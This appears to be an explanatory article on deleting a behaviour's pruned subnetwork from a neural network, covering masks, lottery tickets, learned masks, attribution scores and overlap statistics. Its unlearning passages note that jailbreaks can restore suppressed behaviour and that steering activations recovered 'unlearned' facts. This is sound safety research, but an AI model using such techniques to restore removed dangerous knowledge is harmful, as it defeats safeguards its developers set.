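# Removing a behaviour from a neural network by deleting its pruned subnetwork

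## What does it mean to delete a behaviour's subnetwork?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and sends the outcome to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually, over many examples, to reduce the network's error, or loss. Nobody chooses what any particular weight does. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, can have hundreds of billions of weights, and a model uses the same set of weights for everything it can do, from French grammar to Python.

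Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero or removing larger pieces, such as whole neurons, filters in an image network, or attention heads (the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words). In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) remove a neuron by setting its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, along with its bias, a constant added to its input. A mask is a list with a one for each weight or neuron that stays and a zero for each that is removed. The parts that stay make up a subnetwork. If a mask keeps 5% of the weights, its density is 5% and its sparsity is 95%.

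Two tasks can use the same neuron but reach it through different weights, so a neuron mask can show sharing where a weight mask shows none. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compared neurons to mere wires and masked individual weights for this reason.

### The proposal and where it comes from

Suppose a network can do several tasks and its owner wants it to stop doing one of them. The unwanted behaviour is the target task and the others are the retained tasks. The proposal has three steps:

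1. For each task, find a mask whose subnetwork can do that task.
2. Compare the masks. Weights in one task's mask only are exclusive to it, and weights in two or more masks are shared.
3. Delete the target task's subnetwork by setting its weights to zero.

People still carry out step 1 on new kinds of network. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) took agents trained on several tasks and pruned out a subnetwork for each task. In a simple grid world, most of the subnetworks did best on their own task and worse on the others, though one was weak and erratic. A mask can only pick out specialisation that training has produced, and in an underwater simulator, where the full network had not learned to perform well, the subnetworks showed none.

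Pruning comes from engineering, where the usual aim is to save storage, computation or energy while keeping a network's abilities. Pochinkov and Schoots instead prune to remove an ability. The logic of deletion is older and comes from lesion studies in neuroscience, in which a researcher looks at which abilities disappear when part of a brain is damaged. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about the limits of that logic, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. Those with a faulty display all have a damaged video card. She can conclude that the card is necessary for the display, but she has learned very little about how a computer works.

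The motive for deleting behaviours comes largely from AI safety. A coding assistant has a lot of knowledge it never needs, and some of what a general model knows could help someone build a weapon. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, argue that narrower models could be cheaper to run, easier to understand and less dangerous. They note that narrowing a model would be trivial if some skills used one set of neurons and other skills used a different set, because one could prune the first set and keep the second. Nothing in ordinary training favours this separation, and they found that it often doesn't occur.

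### Sufficient, necessary, exclusive

A mask for task A invites the phrase "the weights responsible for A". That phrase can mean any of these:

- **Sufficiency.** With every other weight at zero, the subnetwork still does A.
- **Necessity.** With only the subnetwork's weights at zero, the network can no longer do A.
- **Exclusivity.** A needs these weights and no other task does.

Pruning for a task normally tests sufficiency, since the pruner removes weights and checks that what remains still works. Deletion depends on the subnetwork being necessary for the behaviour, or the behaviour will survive, and exclusive to it, or something else will break. So even a good method can find a good mask for A that is the wrong thing to delete.

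Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, point out that a subnetwork can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. If a subnetwork performs one indispensable stage of a longer computation, the behaviour needs it, but it cannot produce the behaviour alone. If a network does the same job twice, either copy is sufficient and neither is necessary. Such redundancy makes deletion harder in practice, because a "backup" part often takes over when another is removed. This is partly why Pochinkov and Schoots prune in many small rounds and recalculate which neurons matter after each.

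Whether a part is sufficient for a behaviour also depends on the rest of the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through a toy circuit for the words "Nobel Peace", in which an attention head feeds a neuron in the next layer. Corrupting the signal at either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. Corrupting the whole input and restoring only the neuron's output brings the behaviour back, but the neuron is sufficient here only because the restored output already contains the result of the head's work. Keeping that neuron's weights and zeroing the rest would leave it with nothing to act on.

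Researchers put numbers on sufficiency and necessity by comparing scores on the target task. In the version that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses, *m* is the score, and "nothing" stands for a network with every component knocked out:

faithfulness = [*m*(subnetwork alone) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(whole network) − *m*(nothing)]

completeness = [*m*(everything except the subnetwork) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(whole network) − *m*(nothing)]

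The ideal is a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole network scores 90% on task A and the fully knocked-out network scores 10%. If the subnetwork alone scores 82%, its faithfulness is 72/80, or 0.9. If the network without the subnetwork scores 18%, completeness is 8/80, or 0.1. The paper knocks out a neuron by fixing its activity at its average value, which is gentler than setting it to zero, as deletion does. Both numbers measure only task A, so a subnetwork could score a perfect 1 and 0 even if every other task relies on it.

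Chang and Bergen looked for the weights that let a language model make bigram predictions, which are guesses at the next word from the current word alone. In Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, about 1.4 million of the 805 million weights outside the word-embedding tables (0.17%) were enough. With only those weights, the model's word-by-word predictions correlated at 0.959 with true bigram statistics. When bigram subnetworks were removed from the full models, the text became incoherent and simply repeated one frequent token, whereas removing random subnetworks of the same size did almost nothing. The subnetwork is sufficient for bigram guessing, but the model also needs it for sensible prediction of any kind, so deleting it to remove bigram guessing would make the whole model unusable.

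Csordás and colleagues describe how to test whether task A's weights are exclusive to A with respect to task B. The experimenter inverts A's mask, which sets A's weights to zero and keeps everything else, and then measures both tasks. If performance on A collapses and performance on B holds, A's weights are exclusive in this sense. Running A's subnetwork on B only shows whether A's weights suffice for B, and B may fail there yet still need some of them. Csordás and colleagues add that the method suits only weights that are entirely disjoint. Where the masks overlap, inverting A's mask also removes some of B's weights, so a fall in B's score doesn't show whether B needs A's remaining weights.

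A study of a computer chip shows why "as far as B is concerned" is a serious restriction. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an old Atari console and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether three games would still start. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped exactly one game, such as Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call the finding that these transistors are specific to one game "grossly misleading". The transistors do small general jobs, such as parts of an addition, that happened to matter for only one of the three games. If a fourth game had been tested, some of them would probably have affected it too. The same mistake is easy to make with neural networks, especially since a language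 model has far more than three behaviours.

### Three deletion rules on a network of 100 weights

Suppose a network has 100 weights. The mask for task A, the one to remove, keeps 30 of them, and the mask for task B, which should survive, keeps 40. The masks share 10 weights, which is no sign that the tasks are related, since two random masks of these sizes would share 12 on average. That leaves 20 weights only in A's mask, 30 only in B's, and 40 in neither.

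| Rule | Weights deleted | Left of A's 30 | Left of B's 40 | Left of the 40 unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all of A's mask | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Delete only A's exclusive weights | 20 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Keep only B's mask | 60 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

Deleting all of A's mask makes the inverted-mask test of Csordás and colleagues permanent. Of the three options, it is the most thorough at removing the weights that the pruner found for A, but it also removes the ten weights that A shares with B, which are a quarter of B's weights. The count doesn't show how much this harms B, because B may be able to do without the shared weights or may need them to process its input.

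Deleting only the weights exclusive to A's mask leaves B's mask intact, but it also leaves a third of A's. Pochinkov and Schoots use a similar but graded rule. They divide each neuron's importance for the target task by its importance for the retained task and remove the neurons with the highest ratios, so a neuron that is very important to both tasks tends to stay.

This rule leaves B's weights untouched, but it can still change B's answer. Pruning showed that B's 40 weights can do B when the other 60 are all zero, but this deletion sets only 20 of those 60 to zero. Suppose one of A's exclusive weights pushes B's answer up and an unclaimed weight pushes it down by the same amount. The two cancel in the full network, and both are absent from B's subnetwork. Deleting A's exclusive weights removes the upward push but leaves the downward one, so B's answer shifts down even though every weight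 in its mask is still there.

Keeping only B's mask avoids this, because the pruner tested B on exactly the network that remains. But it also deletes the 40 weights that are in no mask. If the network also did tasks C, D and E, for which nobody made a mask, it may well lose the ability to do those too. That is the intention when someone wants a narrow model, but it rules the method out for removing a single skill from a general assistant.

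The table also shows that keeping only B's mask leaves A with the same ten weights as deleting A's exclusive ones. For A, the two rules differ only in the unclaimed weights, which might hold a backup copy of A. Keeping only B's mask deletes those weights too, but even that doesn't guarantee that A is gone. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of puzzles and pruned as hard as they could while keeping the skill at one family recoverable. They could often still recover some skill at the other, though how much depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks it was gone.

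### Suppressing a behaviour and erasing what lies behind it

A network that no longer shows a behaviour may still contain the knowledge behind it. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model towards answers that people rate highly. Pochinkov and Schoots note that this can suppress a behaviour without eradicating the knowledge, since adversarial prompts ("jailbreaks") bring the behaviour out again. Zeroing weights can also leave the knowledge in place, even though it seems more final than retraining.

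*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats a language model as a backbone, which builds internal representations of the text, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a piece of information can reduce the amount that reaches the output to nearly zero, but the amount that remains in the representations depends only on the backbone. If a behaviour's subnetwork consists mostly of decoder weights, deleting it would stop the model from expressing the knowledge but leave the knowledge in the representations.

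Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in practice in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught models a set of facts in five languages, applied unlearning methods and found that the changes were mainly in the later layers. Without retraining, they then recovered 50% of the "unlearned" knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model by shifting each model's internal activity in a single fixed direction while it answered. The unlearning had blocked access to the facts but left most of them in place, at least in Gemma.

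*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) expands the distinction into a three-level scale. With behavioural suppression, the model doesn't output the knowledge under ordinary prompts. With attenuation, its internal representations of the knowledge are weaker but still present. True forgetting would hold even against an attacker who can inspect and alter the weights, and the survey describes it as an open problem for large language models.

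Surveys disagree about how to classify pruning. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that locate and prune the relevant weights under "suppression-intended" unlearning. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives its top mark for robust forgetting to the locate-then-unlearn family, which includes methods that edit weights as well as methods that remove them. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because *SoK* sorts methods by their aim and the other survey grades their results. But a top mark for the whole family looks generous, because a deletion erases knowledge only if the mask caught every copy of it, which is very hard to establish. Chang and Bergen describe a strict form of completeness, under which a mask must include every weight that could affect the behaviour after *some* other set of weights had been removed.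 Checking this means trying every possible set, and the toy network of 100 weights has about 10<sup>30</sup> of them. In practice, researchers attack the pruned network, for example by retraining it, and see what comes back.

### Removing a capability and removing data

The word "unlearning" also covers a different goal, undoing the influence of particular training data. This goal grew out of privacy law, especially the European "right to be forgotten". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for that goal. By their definition, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without a specified set of training examples. Pochinkov and Schoots explicitly use the term differently, to mean removing an ability that a dataset exemplifies, such as writing code. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language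 Models* (2024) includes both goals in one definition.

A model can lose the influence of particular training data without losing a behaviour, or the reverse. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) imagine retraining an image model without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman. Those pictures no longer influence the model, but it might still draw something very like him by generalising from the rest of its training data. The ability to work out how to make a toxic molecule is even harder to trace to particular data, because it may depend on patterns spread across many documents.

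Yoon and colleagues consider a model trained on mathematical reasoning examples that its developer had no right to use. Making the model fail on those exact problems would satisfy a careless test but leave intact the general skill it learned from them. Deleting a "mathematics subnetwork" could remove too much. If a model retrained without the disputed examples would still be good at mathematics, the deletion has removed ability that did not depend on them.

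## How does pruning find the weights that a task needs?

The first step of the proposal is to find a mask for each task. Some methods do this by repeatedly retraining the network while removing weights. Others leave the trained weights as they are and either search for a mask directly or score each weight by how much removing it would hurt performance. The choice of method matters because different methods often pick different weights.

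### Iterative magnitude pruning

The best-known method is iterative magnitude pruning. For task A, it goes like this:

1. Save a copy of the network's weights.
2. Train the network on A.
3. Rank the remaining weights by magnitude, meaning their distance from zero.
4. Set a fixed share of them to zero permanently, starting with the smallest.
5. Reset the survivors to their saved values.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the mask is sparse enough or performance on A starts to fall.

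The share pruned in step 4 is typically 20%, according to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026). Each round takes that share from the weights that remain, so the density after *n* rounds is 0.8<sup>n</sup>, which is 80% after one round, 64% after two and 10.7% after ten. Getting below 5% takes 14 rounds, each with its own training run. A researcher who wants masks for ten tasks has to repeat the whole process ten times, which is a serious obstacle with a large language model.

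The ranking uses each weight's magnitude and no information about task A, so the mask is specific to A only to the extent that training on A made some weights large and left others small. Magnitude is a rule of thumb for importance and, as *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) points out, does not measure how pruning affects the loss. A small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large signal.

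### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning by magnitude is fairly old, but the reset in step 5 comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). Engineers already knew that they could often remove 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, although the small network that remained was hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin found that it trained well if they reset each remaining weight to its initial random value.

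The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone, can match the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket because its random starting weights happen to suit training.

One test in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" used a small network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, training reached its best point 38% sooner than in the full network. Accuracy held up until only about 3% of the weights remained. Networks with the same masks but new random starting weights learned more slowly the more weights they had lost, and their accuracy was already falling with 21% left. Pruning in a single step also produced winning tickets, but pruning over repeated rounds produced smaller ones.

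The lottery ticket result is evidence about which weights can *learn* a task. Resetting the weights erases what they had learned, so a winning ticket can't do the task until it is trained again. This didn't matter to Frankle and Carbin, who wanted to make training more efficient, but it is a problem for anyone using the same mask to locate a behaviour in a trained network.

Resetting the weights to their initial values also fails in deeper networks. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) explains that iterative pruning finds winning tickets in these networks only if the weights return to their values from slightly after the start of training, which is called rewinding. The paper avoids the repeated pruning cycle and instead treats the choice of mask as an optimisation problem.

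### Subnetworks in BERT

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), Chen, Frankle and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early language model with 110 million weights. BERT's developers first trained it to fill in hidden words (masked language modelling). Users then train it a little further on their own task. In each round of pruning, Chen and colleagues removed 10% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their pretrained values. They did this separately for masked language modelling and for ten other tasks.

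They looked for the sparsest subnetwork that, after training on the task, still matched the full model to within one standard deviation. They reached sparsities of 40% to 90%. The table shows six of the eleven tasks. The scores use different scales, so only those in the same row can be compared.

| Task | Sparsity reached | Full BERT | Pruned subnetwork | Random mask, same sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
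| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 |
| MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 |
| Masked language modelling | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 |
| QQP (spotting duplicate questions) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 |
| WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 |

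The random masks do much worse on almost every task, so pruning is selecting weights that matter for the task. WNLI is the exception, but its 90% sparsity means little because the full model gets only 54.9% on a two-way choice, which leaves hardly any skill to preserve. The sparsity of a task's subnetwork, and therefore its size, also depends heavily on how much loss the researcher will accept. When Chen and colleagues required a subnetwork to match or beat the full model's average score, the sparsity dropped from 90% to 70% for QQP and from 40% to 20% for SQuAD.

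Chen and colleagues also tested whether a mask found for one task works for another. They pruned every subnetwork to 70% sparsity, trained it on each of the other tasks and compared the result with that task's own subnetwork. The mask from masked language modelling did at least as well in every case, so they called it universal. Only three of the eleven masks, including the universal one, transferred to more than two other tasks. Masks from tasks with more training data tended to transfer better, but the researchers saw no sign that masks transferred better between similar kinds of task.

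The paper's conclusion that the masks are specific to their tasks looks too strong. Seven of the eleven masks transfer to at least half of the other tasks if a drop of 2.5 points is allowed. The masks for the ten ordinary tasks also overlapped by more than 90% in the weights they removed, probably because a short round of extra training barely changes which of BERT's weights are large. Pruning the pretrained weights directly, without training on any task, gave a mask that transferred about as well as the best of the ten. So in a large pretrained model, ranking weights by magnitude may mostly select the ones that pretraining made large, and depend only slightly on what the task needs.

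### One subnetwork per task

BERT's masks came from separate copies of the model, one for each task, but the proposal requires several masks on one network. Both of the main ways to get these masks with magnitude pruning produce a new network in the process.

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Sharing Architectures for Multiple Tasks*, prune the same starting network once per task. Their tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names and marking phrases. For each task they:

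1. start from the common weights and train on that task's data alone;
2. remove the smallest 10% of the remaining weights, reset the rest and repeat, saving the mask from every round;
3. keep the mask that does best on held-out data.

They then put all three masks on one network and train the tasks together. Each batch comes from a single task, passes through that task's subnetwork and updates only the weights in it. A weight in two masks gets updates from both tasks. On one standard dataset, the chosen masks each kept 45% to 56% of the weights and together covered about three quarters of the network. This shared network did better on all three tasks than three separately trained networks, with a quarter as many weights as those three combined.

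The masks overlap a good deal, but this alone doesn't show that the tasks are related. The method was also unstable at first, so Sun and colleagues had to train the shared network briefly on all tasks before pruning. They report that this warm-up made two masks for the *same* task more alike. Without it, much of any difference between two masks may be noise.

PackNet adds tasks to a network one at a time. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) illustrate this with a filter of 25 weights. After the network learns task 1, the pruner removes the 15 smallest weights, and a short retraining recovers the lost accuracy. The remaining ten weights are then frozen permanently. The network learns task 2 by training the 15 free weights while still using the ten frozen ones. The pruner then removes five of the 15, which leaves ten weights for task 2 and five for task 3.

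In the real experiments, Mallya and Lazebnik removed 50% or 75% of each task's new weights from every layer in a single round. At 75%, task 1 keeps 25% of the network, task 2 takes 18.75% and task 3 about 14%. They started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and added the recognition of birds, cars and flowers. With 75% pruning, the error on birds was 25.0%, compared with 22.6% for a separate network used only for birds. The errors on cars and flowers were within two percentage points of those of their own dedicated networks. The error on ImageNet rose from 28.4% to 30.9% after the first pruning and then stayed there, because the weights it kept were frozen.

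To run a task, the user switches on the weights of that task and of every earlier one. Task 3's mask therefore contains all of task 1's, and this nesting affects deletion. In *Continual prune-and-select*, Dekhovich, Tax and colleagues (2023) also froze old weights, but let a new task leave out the ones it doesn't need. They also replaced magnitude with a score that multiplies each weight by the average size of the signal passing through it, then divides by the total of all such contributions at the receiving neuron. A small weight can therefore outrank a larger one if its input signal is strong enough.

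In both schemes, the masks describe the tasks well because training restricted each task to the weights in its mask. Today's large language models were not trained that way, so a researcher looking for a behaviour in one needs a method that doesn't change the trained weights.

### Learned masks

Csordás and colleagues freeze the trained network and use gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Each mask entry must be one or zero, which is difficult for gradient descent because it works by small adjustments. They don't allow values in between because the mask could then rescale weights and so change what the network computes.

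Their solution is to learn a probability of keeping each weight. Every weight gets an adjustable number *l*, and at each training step the method draws two random numbers, *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub>, between 0 and 1 and computes

*s* = σ( [*l* − log(log *U*<sub>1</sub> / log *U*<sub>2</sub>)] / τ )

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. This is a Gumbel-sigmoid sample. If *s* is above 0.5 the weight stays for that step, and otherwise it is zero. The formula looks odd, but the random term has exactly the distribution that makes the chance of keeping the weight equal to σ(*l*). At the start *l* is about 2.2, so each weight stays in 90% of draws.

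Rounding *s* to one or zero would normally block the gradient. The method rounds when it runs the network but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, a common trick called a straight-through estimator. The loss has two parts:

loss = error on task A + α × (sum of all the *l* values)

The second part, the sparsity penalty, pushes every *l* down at the same steady rate, so a weight survives only if the error on A pushes its *l* up enough to offset the penalty. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose σ(*l*) is above 0.5.

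The constant α sets how strong the penalty is. If it is too low, useless weights stay in every mask and tasks seem to share more weights than they do, while a value that is too high removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues tune α by training a mask on everything the network does. They raise α until performance starts to drop, then lower it until performance is adequate, for example above 95% of the original.

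The masks were quite stable. In small image networks, two masks trained separately for the same pair of image classes had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 93%. IoU is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. But this stability depends on the network having one main way to do the task. In one experiment with a language network, the word representations were so large that many different sets of input weights would have worked equally well. Each weight ended up with a low chance of being kept, so the 0.5 threshold removed the entire layer. Csordás and colleagues had to shrink the word representations to get a usable mask. In another of their experiments, a network seemed to hold several subnetworks that could each do the same task.

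A more basic problem is that training a mask can create a skill instead of finding one. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) trained masks on networks with random, untrained weights, so any skill had to come from the choice of which weights to keep. On a ten-way clothing recognition test, a random mask got 9% right, roughly chance. An established mask-learning method called edge-popup reached 78% with 90% of the weights removed, and their own method reached 83% with 81% removed.

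A subnetwork's high score doesn't prove that the network was using it. Csordás and colleagues argue that their masks do find weights the network uses, because they train them on tasks the network already does well, and the easiest way for a mask to succeed is to keep the weights that already do the task. They tested this by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked half should not work with the untouched half. In nearly all cases, accuracy dropped only a little. The exception was a very large network on a simple addition task, and a smaller version of the same network behaved normally. This is decent evidence for small networks, but weaker evidence for very large ones, where the mask has far more weights to choose from.

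Using a learned mask also assumes that individual weights or neurons are the right units to sort. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to store functions that way. It might spread one function over many weights, each of which also contributes to several others. A binary mask can't separate functions stored like this, however well it is trained.

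### Scores for the damage that removal does

The obvious way to find the weights that task A needs is to set each component to zero in turn and measure how much the loss on that task rises. This rise is the component's ablation score. The method needs no theory and very little can go wrong, but it is slow, since covering every weight in BERT would take 110 million tests. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that single removals would also miss the interactions between components.

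An attribution score replaces the experiment with an estimate. The gradient *g* of a weight is the slope of the loss: how fast the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting a weight *w* to zero moves it by −*w*. Slope times distance gives

change in loss ≈ −*w* × *g*

If a weight is 0.5 and its slope is −0.2, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1. People accept this approximation because a single backward pass, the same computation that training uses at every step, gives the slopes of all the weights at once.

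The approximation treats the loss as a straight line, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as (*w* − 3)<sup>2</sup>, and training has found the best value, 3. The slope there is zero, so the formula predicts no damage from deleting the weight, but setting it to zero raises the loss from 0 to 9. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* gives this as the reason many pruning methods use curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes. The classic method, Optimal Brain Damage, estimates the damage as half the curvature times *w*<sup>2</sup>. In this example that is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, which is exactly right because the loss is a parabola. The estimate is less accurate for real losses, which aren't perfect parabolas, and it also ignores interactions between weights.

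The straight-line estimate has another flaw when a network has several tasks. If the network has fully minimised the sum of its losses on tasks A and B, the slopes of the two losses cancel at every weight. A weight whose deletion seems to raise A's loss by 0.1 will also seem to lower B's loss by 0.1. Deleting the weights that matter most to A would therefore appear to help B, even if both tasks badly need them. The effect is weaker in practice, because real networks have many tasks and never settle exactly at a minimum, but it is still a good reason to confirm the top-scoring weights by actually removing them.

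A common fix is to average the slope at several points between the original value and the replacement, which is the idea behind integrated gradients. In the parabola example, the average slope between 3 and 0 is −3, and multiplying it by the change in value, also −3, gives the correct 9.

### Do the methods agree?

In theory, some attribution and mask-learning methods are closely related. Arora and colleagues prove that, in their own form of mask learning, the first gradient is a simple attribution score and a single training step gives integrated gradients on average. Attribution is therefore roughly mask learning stopped almost immediately. Further training can pick up interactions, because each new gradient is computed on a network whose mask has already changed.

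In practice, different methods rank components differently. When Arora and colleagues compared their fully trained method with the usual alternatives on language models, the rankings differed mostly in the MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Their method also led a public benchmark, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But that benchmark tests whether the top-ranked components are sufficient for the model to give its usual answer when the activity of the rest is replaced, so the lead doesn't show that the method is best at finding weights to delete.

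Mask learning and attribution can also be combined. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses quick attribution scores to discard most of a model's connections, then learns a mask over the rest. The attribution threshold has to be lenient. On a task where the model must identify which of two named people receives an object, some of the attention heads involved work only in combination with others and score low on their own, so a strict threshold would discard them.

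Different pruning methods also remove different parts of image networks. *Resource-Aware Neural Network Pruning Using Graph-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared learned masks with magnitude masks and found that they removed similar amounts from each layer but not the same parts. The learned mask cut computation by 69%, compared with 52% for magnitude pruning.

*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) comes closest to explaining why this happens. It compares two kinds of score for a channel, which is the output of one filter. One kind measures how much information the channel's activity carries about the right answer. The other uses local information, such as how well other channels in the same layer could replace it. Across three networks, pruning by the local scores retained 7 to 10 percentage points more accuracy than pruning by the first kind. A channel can carry a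 lot of information about a task and still be dispensable because other channels in its layer carry the same information. On one of the three networks, however, pruning by plain magnitude worked better than either kind of score.

The most extreme disagreement comes from Christopherson and colleagues' experiment on untrained networks. They ran several methods on identical random weights, removed 90% of the weights, and measured accuracy without any training. Edge-popup's mask got 78%, the mask from iterative magnitude pruning got 64%, and two methods that score weights by their gradients before training got around 10%. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the last two methods look for subnetworks that will do well after training, but it shows that a mask that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

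### What each mask means for deletion

A mask found with retraining shows which weights are enough to relearn the task, but the original network may use entirely different weights to do it. There may also be many such masks. According to *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), pretrained language models contain many sparse subnetworks that are sufficient for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and a large enough random selection of weights reliably gives one. Random masks did badly in BERT, so this depends on the setting. Where it holds, there is no single "subnetwork for this task".

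A learned mask shows which of the network's existing weights are enough for the task when all the others are set to zero. Because of the sparsity penalty, the mask also tends to leave out weights the task can do without, including weights that duplicate what the kept ones do.

Ablation scores measure what removing a weight would damage, and attribution scores estimate it. Of the three approaches, only this one directly addresses the effect of deletion. It can still miss weights that the task uses, usually because of redundancy. Suppose a network does task A through two separate chains of weights, 1–2 and 3–4, either of which is enough. A third chain, 5–6, is idle but could learn A if trained.

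| Method | Weights it could pick | Result of deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative magnitude pruning | 5 and 6 | A survives, because the network never used them |
| Learned mask | 1 and 2 | A survives through 3 and 4 |
| Ablation scores, one weight at a time | None, as every score is zero | Nothing changes |

All three fail here, but the scores are the easiest to fix. Once weight 1 is removed, weights 3 and 4 become essential and their scores rise sharply. Pochinkov and Schoots take advantage of this by pruning in small rounds.

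One could also train a mask for removal from the start, by rewarding it when deleting the chosen weights makes the network fail at A but still do B. In the example, the mask would have to include at least one weight from each working chain. Random sampling helps because some draws will, by chance, break both chains at once and show that A then fails.

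## Does overlap between two masks show that the tasks are related?

Once every task has a mask, the second step of the proposal is to compare them. If two masks share many weights, the tasks may be related, and deleting one mask may damage the other task. Sun and colleagues expect closely related tasks to produce similar subnetworks and loosely related tasks to produce different ones, and there is some evidence for this, mostly from image networks. But overlap also depends on how large the masks are, how the pruner chose them and which inputs the tasks have in common, and these effects can easily be larger than the effect of relatedness.

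### Two measures of overlap

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of weights the masks share by the number in at least one of them. Csordás and colleagues add intersection over minimum (IoMin), which divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask.

Both are 0 when the masks share nothing and 1 when they are identical, but they can differ widely when one mask is much larger than the other. Suppose A's mask keeps 10 weights and B's keeps 50, including all ten of A's. IoMin is 1 because A's mask lies entirely inside B's, but IoU is 10/50, or 0.2, the highest possible for masks of these sizes. In a network that Csordás and colleagues trained to add and multiply, the multiplication mask kept about 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so their IoU could not have exceeded about 0.26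 however much the two operations had in common.

### How much do two random masks share?

Suppose one mask keeps a share *p* of the weights, chosen at random, and another independently keeps a share *q*. A given weight is in both masks with probability *pq* and in at least one of them with probability *p* + *q* − *pq*. Dividing one by the other gives

chance IoU ≈ *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

The result is approximate because the average of a ratio isn't exactly the ratio of the averages, but the difference is negligible in a network with thousands of weights. For IoMin, the overlap expected by chance is *pq* divided by the smaller of *p* and *q*, which is the density of the larger mask.

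| Density of both masks | Chance IoU | Chance IoMin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 |

An IoU is almost meaningless without the masks' density, because an IoU of 0.5 is a lot of overlap for masks that keep 20% of the weights and remarkably little for masks that keep 90%.

In the earlier example of a network with 100 weights, the masks kept 30 and 40 weights and shared 10. Their IoU is 10/60, or 0.17, compared with 0.12/0.58, or 0.21, expected by chance. Their IoMin is 0.33, compared with 0.40 expected by chance. Both values are below chance, so the overlap is no evidence that the tasks are related. It is also no evidence that the network uses separate weights for the tasks, because the number of weights that random masks share has a standard deviation of a little over two, and 10 is within one standard deviation of the expected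 12.

Large networks have the opposite problem: almost any departure from chance is statistically significant. With a million weights and the same densities, random masks share 120,000 weights on average, with a standard deviation of about 220. An overlap of 121,000 would be more than four standard deviations above chance, but it would raise the IoU only from 0.207 to 0.209, which is too small a difference to matter.

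The overlap also depends on whether a researcher counts the weights that the masks keep or the weights that they remove. Two random masks that each keep 10% of the weights have an IoU of 0.05 for the kept weights and 0.82 for the removed ones. Chen and colleagues found an overlap of more than 90% between BERT's task masks, but they counted removed weights. If that figure is an IoU at 70% sparsity, the level of their transfer tests, two random masks would have an IoU of 0.54. BERT's masks are still far more alike than random ones, but the difference is smaller than a reader might assume from the 90% figure alone.

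The meaning of an overlap figure depends on how overlap is measured. Suppose that, at 60% sparsity, the weights removed for two tasks overlap by 58%. If this is intersection over union (IoU), random masks would overlap by about 43%, so the two masks are more alike than chance predicts. If it is the share of one task's removed weights that the other task also removes, chance is 60%, so the masks overlap no more than random ones would.

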